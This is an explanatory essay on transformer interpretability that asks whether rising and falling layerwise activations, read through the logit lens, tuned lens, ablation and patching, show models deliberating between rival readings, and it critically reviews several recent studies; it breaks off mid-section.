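# Do Transformers Deliberate Between Layers? What Rising and Falling Activations Show

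## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes a list of numbers for each token through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses the fragment "After the politician signed the bill", which can be read in two ways. In the object reading, the bill is what the politician signed, and a comma can come next. In the new-subject reading, the first clause ends at "signed" and "the bill" is the subject of the main clause, so "was" can come next, as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the archive".

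Researchers can record the numbers passed between layers, and they often find that a pattern tied to one possible answer grows for some layers and then shrinks or vanishes. The model may sometimes have considered that answer and rejected it, but the rise and fall alone is not enough to show this.

For the politician's bill, holding two readings would mean that the activations contain a separate trace of each, and that changing either trace changes the probability of that reading's continuation. Giving some probability to both the comma and "was" is not enough, because a network could produce that split from a single internal state, something like "ambiguous verb here". Dropping a reading would mean that its trace stops influencing the output. This fragment gives no reason to drop either reading, since the words so far fit both and the best prediction leaves both continuations open. Replacing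 "signed" with "arrived", which takes no object, would give the network evidence for dropping one.

### The residual stream

At each token position the network keeps one vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own; every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. If x(i) is the stream that enters layer i, and c(i) is what the layer adds, then

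x(i+1) = x(i) + c(i).

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) call c(i) the layer's contribution. A component "reads" the stream only in the sense that it multiplies the stream by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" only in the sense that it adds a vector to the stream.

A layer's contribution has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention runs first, in several parallel units called heads. Each head scores its own position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Only attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It converts the stream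 into a larger set of numbers called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and converts the result back into a vector that is added to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes heads as mainly moving and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

Expanding the formula from the first layer to the last shows that the final stream equals the token's starting vector plus all the contributions. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so a later layer can delete a vector only by adding its negative. Because contributions persist by default, it is interesting when one disappears.

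Subtracting one layer's contribution from the final sum does not give the vector that the model would have produced without that layer. Each contribution is a nonlinear function of everything added before it, so removing a layer also changes what later layers add.

The unembedding, at the top of the stack, is a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the final stream at the last position into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A readout is any number that a researcher computes from an intermediate activation and takes as a sign of what the activation represents. One example is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. The comma and "was" stand for two candidates, which are the answers or interpretations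 that the input leaves open. A candidate's trajectory is its series of readouts from the first layer to the last.

Modern models normalise the stream before each attention or MLP block, as Ferrando and colleagues note, meaning they rescale it to a standard length. This matters a great deal for trajectories because each component receives the stream's direction but very little information about its length.

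Some recent designs depart from the plain sum. In Attention Residuals, a method from the developers of the Kimi models, each layer receives a weighted mix of earlier outputs, with weights that the network learns to compute. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the formula. A contribution can then fade at a later layer because its weight drops, even if no layer writes a vector to cancel it. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek widens the stream to several times its usual size and uses a learned matrix to mix its parts between layers. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models. The arithmetic below holds for the standard design.

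### Features, and ways to change them

A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers treat as representing one property or concept, such as "this noun is an object". The dot product of the stream with that direction (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how strongly the feature is present. Single neurons are poor units for this because many respond to unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller cite one that activates on sentences about song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates.

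Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour that involves the concept. They add that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several representations of it in the network, and they list evidence that some concepts do not lie along a single direction. So a candidate can fade along the measured direction and persist in another representation.

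To find directions without choosing them in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large store of activations. For an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(E(x − d) + e) and x̂ = Df + d,

where training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets d and e, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising activity in f, so that most entries of f end up at zero. The SAE thus rewrites the activation as a sum of a few columns of D, each scaled by its entry in f, plus some error. Each entry of f counts as a feature. The SAEs that Hanna and Mueller used on Pythia-70m, a small research model, had 32,768 features each, and the pair found one feature that activates on object nouns and another, in a different layer, that activates on the subjects of certain clauses.

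An active feature shows that a pattern is present, but testing whether anything depends on that pattern requires an intervention. Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero, and then runs the later layers without it. Hanna and Mueller take the probability of the comma minus the probability of "was", set a feature to zero, and call the resulting change the feature's indirect effect. Doing this for every feature takes a lot of computation, so in practice they estimate the change from gradients. Patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. For example, one could run the model on "After the politician arrived the bill", copy an activation from a middle layer, and insert it at the same place in a run on "After the politician signed the bill". If the probability of "was" rises, the inserted activation carries something that affects the outcome.

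### Depth and sequence

"The model dropped the reading" can refer to two different events. One is a change in depth. As the residual stream at the position of "bill" passes through the layers, a readout can rise and fall before the model produces another token.

When a new token such as "was" arrives, the model runs the same layers at the new position. Heads there can read what earlier layers computed at "bill" but cannot change it, because a head reads from its own position and earlier ones but writes only to its own. The object reading may therefore be strong at "bill" and absent at "was" without any layer having cancelled it, since the new position may not have copied it. This difference is a change along the sequence. The closest analogue in a transformer to a person stumbling at "was" and rereading the sentence also occurs along the sequence, as does a chain of reasoning that a model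 writes before its answer. Neither is evidence about what happens between layers at one token.

The distinction also limits which words in the context can count as evidence. At "bill", the network can use only the words up to and including "bill", so a later "was" cannot explain why a readout fell there.

### From a fall to deliberation

Between "this number went down" and "the model weighed two interpretations" lie several claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

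A *fall* is a decrease in a readout from an earlier layer to a later one, whatever the cause. Recording activations is enough to show that a fall occurred.

*Suppression* is narrower and means that a later component writes against a direction that an earlier one wrote. Researchers have to examine what individual components add, because suppression can't be identified from the running total alone. The claim still concerns only one candidate, so a head that erased the new-subject direction in every sentence would be suppressing it, whatever else the stream contained.

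*Competition* between two candidates means that strengthening one weakens the other by more than output normalisation alone would. Crossing trajectories are not enough to support this causal claim, because something upstream could be driving both. Establishing it requires artificially strengthening the object reading and finding that the new-subject reading weakens.

*Resolution* requires that the winner of the competition depend on the context and affect the answer. The new-subject reading should win after "arrived" and lose after "rejected", which needs an object. The winning reading should then determine whether "was" or the comma ranks higher.

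*Deliberation* is resolution in which the represented candidates enter the computation that chooses between them. Other kinds of resolution are easily mistaken for it. Suppose that "arrived" directly activates a feature for the new-subject reading, and that this feature suppresses the object reading. The context has then resolved the ambiguity, but the verb alone determined the outcome, and the suppression only carried it out. In deliberation, some part of the network would take both readings as inputs, along with any relevant context, and its output would depend on how they compared. Editing one candidate's representation without changing the words should then be able to change which candidate is chosen.

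This is a minimal sense of "deliberate". It doesn't require awareness or anything like pondering, and a few attention heads could in principle meet it. But it still requires far more than an activation that rises and then falls.

### Why a readout falls

A small example shows how little we can conclude from a fall in activation. Let a, b and c be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and let a fourth direction, a′, be at right angles to all three. Suppose the stream at "bill" is 2a + 1b, where a stands for the object reading and b for the new-subject reading. Its length is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24, and a's share of it, which is the cosine of the angle between the stream and a, is 2/2.24 = 0.89. The table shows what happens to a after some possible contributions from a later layer.

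| The later layer adds | Stream afterwards | Coefficient of a | a's share of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2a + 1b | 2 | 0.89 |
| 6c | 2a + 1b + 6c | 2 | 0.31 |
| −2a | 1b | 0 | 0 |
| −2a + 2a′ | 2a′ + 1b | 0 | 0 |

Adding 6c is a case of dilution. The coefficient of a is still 2, but the stream's length has grown to √41, about 6.40, so a's share has dropped to 0.31. This appears as a fall of about two thirds in a readout that normalises first, but not in one that takes the raw dot product. The share of b shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.45 to 0.16, so the object reading remains twice as strong as the competing one, and c may have nothing to do with either.

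Dilution is common in real models. Adding vectors that point in unrelated directions lengthens the stream, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream tends to grow unless contributions systematically oppose what is already there. Each layer's share shrinks as a result, which the Kimi developers call "dilution", according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. Over those 36 layers, the stream grows to almost five times its length, so a vector written at layer 5 and left unchanged would end with about a fifth of its original share.

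The weakening of a is real, not a measuring artefact, because the next block receives the normalised stream. Heimersheim and Turner suspect that networks make use of this effect, because cancelling an old vector exactly would require information about the stream's length, which normalisation hides, whereas adding larger new vectors to outweigh it is easy. They present this as a guess, and they were surprised to find that in some models the stream shrinks over certain layers, which suggests that cancellation is feasible after all. If the guess is right, dilution is one way for a network to clear out old information. But it weakens everything old at about the same rate, so it is a poor way of choosing between two readings written at the same time.

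Adding −2a is cancellation, and it does remove the object reading from the stream. The stream is now 1b, with length 1, so b's share has risen from 0.45 to 1.00 even though no component wrote anything to b. On a plot of normalised readouts, one curve would fall as the other rose, which would misleadingly suggest that the new-subject reading had defeated the object reading.

A component may also cancel earlier output for reasons other than rejecting a candidate. Elhage and colleagues noticed signs that some heads and neurons perform "memory management", clearing out what earlier components wrote, perhaps because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons that use it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in the third layer together erase about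 91% of what one head in the first layer writes. To test the causal link, they removed the early head's output from the part of the later heads' input that determines what they copy. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the early head's output then remained in the stream, compared with 12% in a normal run.

The erased vector happened to point towards certain words. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it appeared to favour "bottom" over "top", so erasing it could look like the model changing its answer. But when Janiak and colleagues fed the early head unrelated text, it appeared to favour "bottom" just as much, so it had not been responding to the cupboard prompt. Patrawala and colleagues, who find that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in much larger models, prefer a bolder interpretation, in which one layer proposes features and the next rejects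 those that do not fit. The subtraction looks the same under either account, and only further experiments can distinguish them.

A layer that adds −2a + 2a′ re-encodes the object reading. Measuring only a cannot distinguish this from cancellation, because the readout falls from 2 to 0 in both cases. But if later layers read a′, the object reading is as strong as before, even though the layer has suppressed the direction a by the definition above. SAEs do not remove this difficulty, because researchers usually train a separate one for each layer, and a feature in one dictionary has no automatic counterpart in the next. A feature that switches off at layer 12 may therefore have a successor under a different number. Researchers could distinguish re-encoding from cancellation by ablating a′ and checking whether the comma loses probability.

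A token's probability can also fall because of the output step alone. Suppose the comma has a logit of 2 and "was" has a logit of 1, ignoring every other token. Softmax gives the comma a probability of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73. If a later layer raises the logit of "was" to 4, the comma's probability drops to e²/(e² + e⁴) = 0.12, although its own logit is still 2 and nothing has suppressed it. If a third token had reached 4 instead, the probabilities of the comma and "was" would both have fallen, to 0.11 and 0.04, with the ratio between them unchanged.

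Probabilities must sum to one, so when one candidate's probability rises, the combined probability of the others falls. This happens in every model and every sentence, so a claim that candidates compete needs evidence other than probabilities moving in opposite directions.

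## Observing the answer as it forms at each layer

The least invasive way to study a trajectory is to run a model unchanged, record the residual stream at every layer and convert each recording into a prediction. Researchers using this method have described models as guessing early, committing at a fixed layer and thinking harder about some tokens than others. Whether those descriptions are accurate depends heavily on how the conversion works.

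### The logit lens

Write N for the model's final normalisation and U for its unembedding matrix. If x(i) is the stream that enters layer i and the network has n layers, the output logits are

logits = N(x(i) + c(i) + c(i+1) + … + c(n)) U.

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, amounts to setting all the remaining contributions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out:

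logit lens at layer i = N(x(i)) U.

To apply it to "After the politician signed the bill", a researcher takes the stream at "bill" as it enters, say, layer 12, normalises it, multiplies it by U and applies softmax. This gives the probability that the model would assign to the comma, "was" and every other token if layer 12 and all later layers were removed. Repeating this at every layer shows how each token's probability changes from layer to layer.

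The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final output. But training rewards only the final output, so the stream doesn't have to be legible in the middle layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that also runs the last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the lens's top token was often the input token for more than half the layers.

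The lens also has a bias, which matters more for the question of deliberation. Suppose the later layers of some model always raise the logit of "was" by 3. The lens leaves those layers out, so its logit for "was" will be too low in every sentence, and every trajectory for "was" will show a late rise that has nothing to do with the politician or the bill. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and compared this with the average in the model's actual output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a very small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits.

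They conclude that we can't interpret a logit-lens trajectory as a belief changing in response to evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, because an agent that knew it would soon think "was" more likely should think so already. Logit-lens readouts do move predictably, so someone who knew the bias could bet against them and profit.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the readout by training a small translator for each layer, which consists of a matrix A and an offset b:

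tuned lens at layer i = N(A x(i) + b) U.

The offset replaces the zero in the logit lens with a constant, which can represent what the later layers add on average. The matrix can correct for changes of encoding. If a layer has re-encoded the object reading from a to a′, as in the earlier example, a translator can learn to map a′ back to the direction that U converts into a comma, so the apparent fall may disappear.

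They trained the translators by adjusting A and b to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one, leaving the model unchanged. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. The predictions were more accurate than the logit lens's across the models they tried, which had up to 20 billion parameters, and the bias was much smaller.

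A readout trained to predict the final answer could pick up anything in the stream that correlates with that answer, including things the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested this by finding the directions that most affected the lens at a given layer, erasing each one from the stream (by setting it to its average value), and running the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

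They also checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions at a layer with values from a different text, then compared the two changes. The match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and for both it was better at later layers. So the tuned lens is least reliable in the early layers, where researchers have used it to claim that models start by guessing.

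Both lenses can express what a layer represents only as next-token predictions, and training can't remove this limit. The object reading of the politician's sentence has no token of its own, so the comma stands in for it, but a model could represent that reading for many layers before the comma's probability changes. Researchers have since built other readouts, such as the Jacobian lens, but the studies below use the logit lens or the tuned lens.

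### Frequent words in the early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points and had GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B predict the next token. They used the tuned lens to record the top token at every layer, including the earliest, and grouped these tokens by how common they are. The ten most frequent tokens, which make up roughly a quarter of the text, formed their own group.

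At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, the final prediction differed from the first layer's top token about 80% of the time when that token was one of the ten, and nearly always when it was outside the hundred most frequent. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, early layers rank common words highest because they have little context, and deeper layers replace them with words that fit.

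The same experiment with the plain logit lens gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. They are probably right, but then the guesses are visible only through a trained translator, which leaves open whether the guessing happens in the model or in the translator.

If the first layer's output held no information about the context, the translator that minimises KL divergence would use only its offset b and output the model's average distribution every time. The top token of that distribution is a very common one. A well-trained lens should therefore rank a frequent token first when the layer's output holds almost no information about the context, whether or not the model has formed a candidate answer.

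Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on the lens. In the first, the average probability it gives to common tokens in early layers matched their average probability in the final output, but a lens that ignored its input and always produced the average distribution would also pass this test perfectly. In the second, stronger check, they retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the influence of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This makes a simple imbalance in the lens's training an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't show that any later layer treats "the" as a proposal.

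Even if the early layers do produce these guesses, I would not count them as rival interpretations, and neither should anyone looking for deliberation. 

When "the" ranks first after "signed the bill", this reflects how common the word is, before the context has had much effect. It corresponds to neither the object reading nor the new-subject reading. A token that fits the context better can overtake it without any act of rejection.

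The comma complicates this because it is a very frequent token as well as the candidate that indicates the object reading. In a sentence with "arrived" in place of "signed", a tuned lens might rank the comma above "was" in the early layers and below it later. The model would appear to have first read "the bill" as an object and then corrected itself, but the comma's early lead could come entirely from its frequency.

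Frequency also complicates the finding that easy words settle early. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that easier predictions need fewer layers. But if the lens ranks "the" top by default, "the" will seem to settle at once whenever it is correct.

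Their results on factual questions are harder to explain by frequency. For correct three-token answers, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top prediction around layer 27 of 32, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the context, "City" is easy to predict, and it becomes readable at a much earlier layer.

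### Choosing among listed options

Multiple-choice questions seem better suited to studying deliberation because the prompt supplies the candidates. Gupta and colleagues gave their models four such tasks, including MMLU, a general knowledge test with answers A to D, and SST, a sentiment test with the answers "positive" and "negative". In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options rose to the top of the tuned-lens ranking. In the second half, they changed places, and Gupta and colleagues write that the model "deliberates" between them at this stage.

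The curves are weak evidence of deliberation. They show average ranks over many questions. In Pythia-6.9B, the middle layers favor option A on MMLU, and "positive" leads on SST almost until the final layer. These preferences are defaults, since they appear regardless of the question. Averages also can't show hesitation on a single question. If the model switches from A to B on half the questions and from B to A on the other half, the average curves stay flat.

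Gupta and colleagues used patching to support the two stages. They took the activation at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it, at the same layer, into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was at an early layer, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative", even though neither was an option. So by a certain depth, the residual stream at the answer position carries enough information to determine which set of options the answer comes from, and this result doesn't depend on any lens.

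The patching result is weaker evidence about how the model chooses within the set of valid options. The patch replaces the whole residual stream at that position, and the measurement records only whether the output is a letter, a sentiment word or something else. The score would be the same whether the network weighed "positive" against "negative" after the insertion point or had already picked one. The patching results also didn't match the lens in Llama3-8B. There, "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, stayed near the top of the sentiment ranking, so the lens registered a full set of valid options later.

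Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, make the bolder claim that each model commits to an answer at one fixed layer. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 2B and Mistral 7B on the question sets CommonsenseQA, QASC, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They drew 100 questions per model from each set and reduced each question to four options. The prompt ended with an open bracket, so the next token should be a letter, and they used the logit lens to rank A, B, C and D at every layer.

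They define the Hard Decision Layer as the one where the average rank of the eventually chosen option improves most. (The formula in the paper has its sign the wrong way round. Rank 1 is the best, so an improvement makes the rank number smaller, and the formula as printed would select the layer with the greatest worsening. The reported layers fit the verbal definition.)

In Qwen, the eventual answer on CommonsenseQA had an average rank of 2.42 just before layer 25, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, and 1.01 at layer 25. Accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.87. The table also includes some results that fit the claim less well.

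| Model and question set | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA, after fine-tuning | 18 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Granite, SuperGPQA | 33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

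Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal state that the layer is the same across question sets and that fine-tuning does not move it. In Qwen and Mistral, the layer is the same across the question sets. Llama's layer is 18 on three sets but 23 on SuperGPQA, where fine-tuning brings it back to 18. Granite's also moves, but only from 32 to 33. SuperGPQA is the hardest of the four sets, and its signal is so weak that the steepest step could easily land on a different layer by chance.

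"Commitment" is also a poor description of Llama, because its ranking of the answers was still changing after the supposed decision at layer 18. On SuperGPQA, accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.32 after that layer, although with 100 questions each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so some of the drop may be noise. On the other three sets, accuracy rose by another 0.14 to 0.17. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18, so it can't have ranked first on more than about two thirds of the questions.

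The model could also have chosen its answer before the Hard Decision Layer, even though accuracy there is near chance. The lens reads only four letters at one position. If the model settled on the content of an option many layers earlier, perhaps at the option's own position, and converted it to a letter only at layer 25, the lens would show chance performance until then. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal take the near-chance accuracy to suggest that the model essentially selects its answer at the Hard Decision Layer, but they acknowledge part of this problem, noting that intermediate layers may activate other forms of the same answer, such as "b" or "second".

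Their experiment with different labels supports this alternative. On the same QASC questions, Llama's accuracy before layer 18 was 0.28 with letters but 0.43 with the labels 1 to 4, so the earlier layers already contained some information about the answer that did not show up with letters. Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 was 0.70 with letters and 0.57 with Roman numerals, yet its final accuracy was slightly higher with the numerals, at 0.77 against 0.72. Changing the labels should make little difference at layer 25 if Qwen only works out the answer there, so at least some of what happens at that layer seems to be writing the label.

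### Prediction depth and difficulty

If a model weighs candidates across its layers, we might expect close calls to take more layers to settle. Testing this requires a measure of when a prediction settles. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced one for image classifiers, called prediction depth, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they compared an image's activation with those of the training images and took the most common class among the 30 nearest. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this class matches the network's final classification and keeps matching it at every later layer.

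Prediction depth was low for clear, typical images and high for mislabelled or confusing ones. Baldock and colleagues also found that predictions for low-depth images were more often correct, and that networks retrained on different samples of the data agreed more on these images. The networks generally learned them earlier in training.

Belrose and colleagues applied the idea to language models by finding the layer after which the tuned lens's top token stops changing. Using 143 versions of Pythia 12B saved during training, they compared this depth with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each question. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave less stable results. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so the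 choice of lens alone can reverse the conclusion.

Prediction depth depends only on the last change, so it can't distinguish a trajectory that looks like hesitation from one that doesn't. For example, a trajectory that alternates between the comma and "was" until layer 20 gets the same depth as one that shows meaningless tokens until layer 20 and then "was".

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, asked whether uncertain answers settle at later layers. They applied the tuned lens to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets. They used wrong answers as a proxy for uncertain ones, which is rough because a model can be confidently wrong, or right by luck.

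On average, the probability of the eventual choice jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but it ended lower for wrong ones. Wrong answers tended to have a greater prediction depth, but the relationship was weak. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of the correlations between wrongness and depth were positive and 80% were below 0.300. Of the 85 correlations printed in their table, however, 95% are positive and 68% are below 0.300, and the largest is 0.484. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

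They also checked whether a model adapts more on tasks it is good at, by comparing its accuracy on each dataset with the gap in depth between its right and wrong answers. The gap grew significantly with accuracy in two of the five models, but there was no significant trend in the two largest.

The weak link has a simple explanation that involves no weighing. Suppose two options end up 0.1 logits apart on one question and 3 apart on another, and each late layer shifts the difference by around 0.2 for unrelated reasons. These shifts can easily swap the top two options near the end on the close question, but not on the other. Close questions will then have greater prediction depths even though the late layers do nothing special on them. Wrong answers in this study finished with lower probabilities, and late swaps are likely under those conditions.

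### Deep-thinking tokens

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) interpret late settling more favourably, as a sign of effort. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long solution before answering, and applied the logit lens to every token of that solution. At each layer, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Measured in bits, this ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

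By their definition, a token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. A token that settles in roughly the last 15% of layers is a "deep-thinking token". In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio of a solution is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

This measure marks only the first time the prediction comes close to the final distribution, although Chen and colleagues present it as a strict notion of settling. A token whose divergence over five layers runs 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0 counts as settled at the second layer, even though the prediction then moves away and returns only at the end. A model that reached an answer, switched to another and then went back to the first would produce this kind of pattern, and the measure would class the token as easy.

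They tested eight model configurations on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 solutions per question. For each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the solutions into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy of each bin. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two combinations. Solution length had an average correlation of −0.594 with accuracy.

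Each of these correlations rests on only five points, and averaging within bins hides how much individual solutions vary, so the relationship for single solutions must be weaker than 0.687 suggests. Self-certainty, a confidence score that uses only the final layer's output, had an average correlation of 0.605 under the same procedure, so the intermediate layers add something, but not a lot. The result also depends on the cutoff. In a test with one model, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 flattened the trend.

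The ratio does seem to help choose between solutions to the same problem. Chen and colleagues generated 48 solutions per problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, with about half the computation. But they computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of solutions that averaged about 6,400, and using the full solutions gave no improvement. Whatever the ratio detects is already present before most of the reasoning, so it is hard to interpret as the total effort that went into a solution.

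"Effort" is a questionable name, because a standard transformer runs the same layers for every token, however late it settles. Tokens differ in how soon the lens's distribution resembles the final one, and this depends a good deal on the kind of token. In an example from Chen and colleagues, words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while tokens that follow "+" or "=" settle late. A solution with more calculation and less connecting prose could have a higher ratio for that reason alone.

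The results also run opposite to those of Kim and colleagues, who found that answers that settle late are slightly more likely to be wrong. Both findings can be true, since one concerns a single answer letter and the other concerns the share of tokens that settle late across a whole written solution. But together they mean we can't simply treat late settling as a sign of more careful thought.

### Two networks with the same trajectory

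Two networks could answer a four-option question about the capital of France, with Paris as option B, in different ways. The first represents all four cities as candidates, compares them at layer 25 and writes the letter of the winner. The second retrieves "Paris" at layer 10 from the words of the question and never represents the other cities as candidates. At layer 25, one of its attention heads finds the option that matches "Paris" and copies that option's letter to the answer position.

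At that position, the lens could give the same trajectory for both networks, with the four letters near chance up to layer 25 and B far ahead from then on. The trajectory would correctly show the layer where B becomes readable, which could help someone choose where to intervene, for example. But it wouldn't show why B appeared, or which of the two networks chose it by comparing candidates. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by strengthening the representation of "Lyon" before layer 25 and checking whether B loses probability to Lyon's letter.

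## Experiments with a tempting wrong answer

A lens trajectory is easier to interpret if researchers know in advance which wrong answer is likely to be tempting. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much bigger and more closely associated with the state. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) compared questions like this with questions that have no tempting wrong answer. If the middle layers favour a wrong answer more when there is a tempting one, lens biases that affect every question alike can't explain the difference.

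The first version of the paper covers three Llama-2 models and two image classifiers. The second version, which has the same title as the NeurIPS 2025 conference paper, covers 18 language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 405 billion, and the same two classifiers. The language models are base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

| Domain | Example | Human data |
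|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | "The capital of Illinois is": Springfield or Chicago | 56 people: accuracy, response time, typing |
| Capitals, recognition | The same, with both cities named in the prompt | 41 people: accuracy, response time |
| Animal categories | "A whale is a type of": mammal or fish | 108 people: accuracy, response time, mouse paths |
| Gender bias | "The soldier is somebody's grandmother. The soldier is a": woman or man | None |
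| Syllogisms | A valid argument with an implausible conclusion: valid or invalid | About 13 responses per item: accuracy, response time |
| Object recognition | Distorted images, 16 categories, no set competitor | 4 to 10 people for each of 17 datasets: accuracy, response time |

For the recall questions, people typed the capital into a box while the experimenters logged each keystroke. Someone who types "Chi", deletes it and writes "Springfield" leaves a record of the conflict. The mouse paths come from an earlier study in which people moved the cursor to one of two categories. A path that bends towards "fish" before ending at "mammal" suggests a similar conflict. The images have no designated wrong answer, so the comparison of items with and without a competitor excludes them.

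### Change of mind and time to decision

Hu and colleagues apply the logit lens after each layer i and compute the log-odds of the two answers, using the first token of each:

d(i) = log p(correct) − log p(competitor).

d(i) is the difference between the two logits, and a negative value means that the competitor, Chicago, has the higher one. Unlike a single token's probability, d(i) isn't affected by a third token's logit. But an increase in d(i) doesn't show whether Springfield's logit rose or Chicago's fell.

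"Change of mind" is the competitor's largest lead at any layer, minus whatever lead it still has at the end. For a network with n layers, this comes to

change of mind = min(0, d(n)) − min(0, d(1), …, d(n)).

"Time to decision" is the first layer from which the log-odds keep their final sign. Here are two invented trajectories for a four-layer network.

| d(1) | d(2) | d(3) | d(4) | Change of mind | Time to decision |
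|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3 | −1 | +2 | 3 | Layer 4 |
| −0.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Layer 1 |

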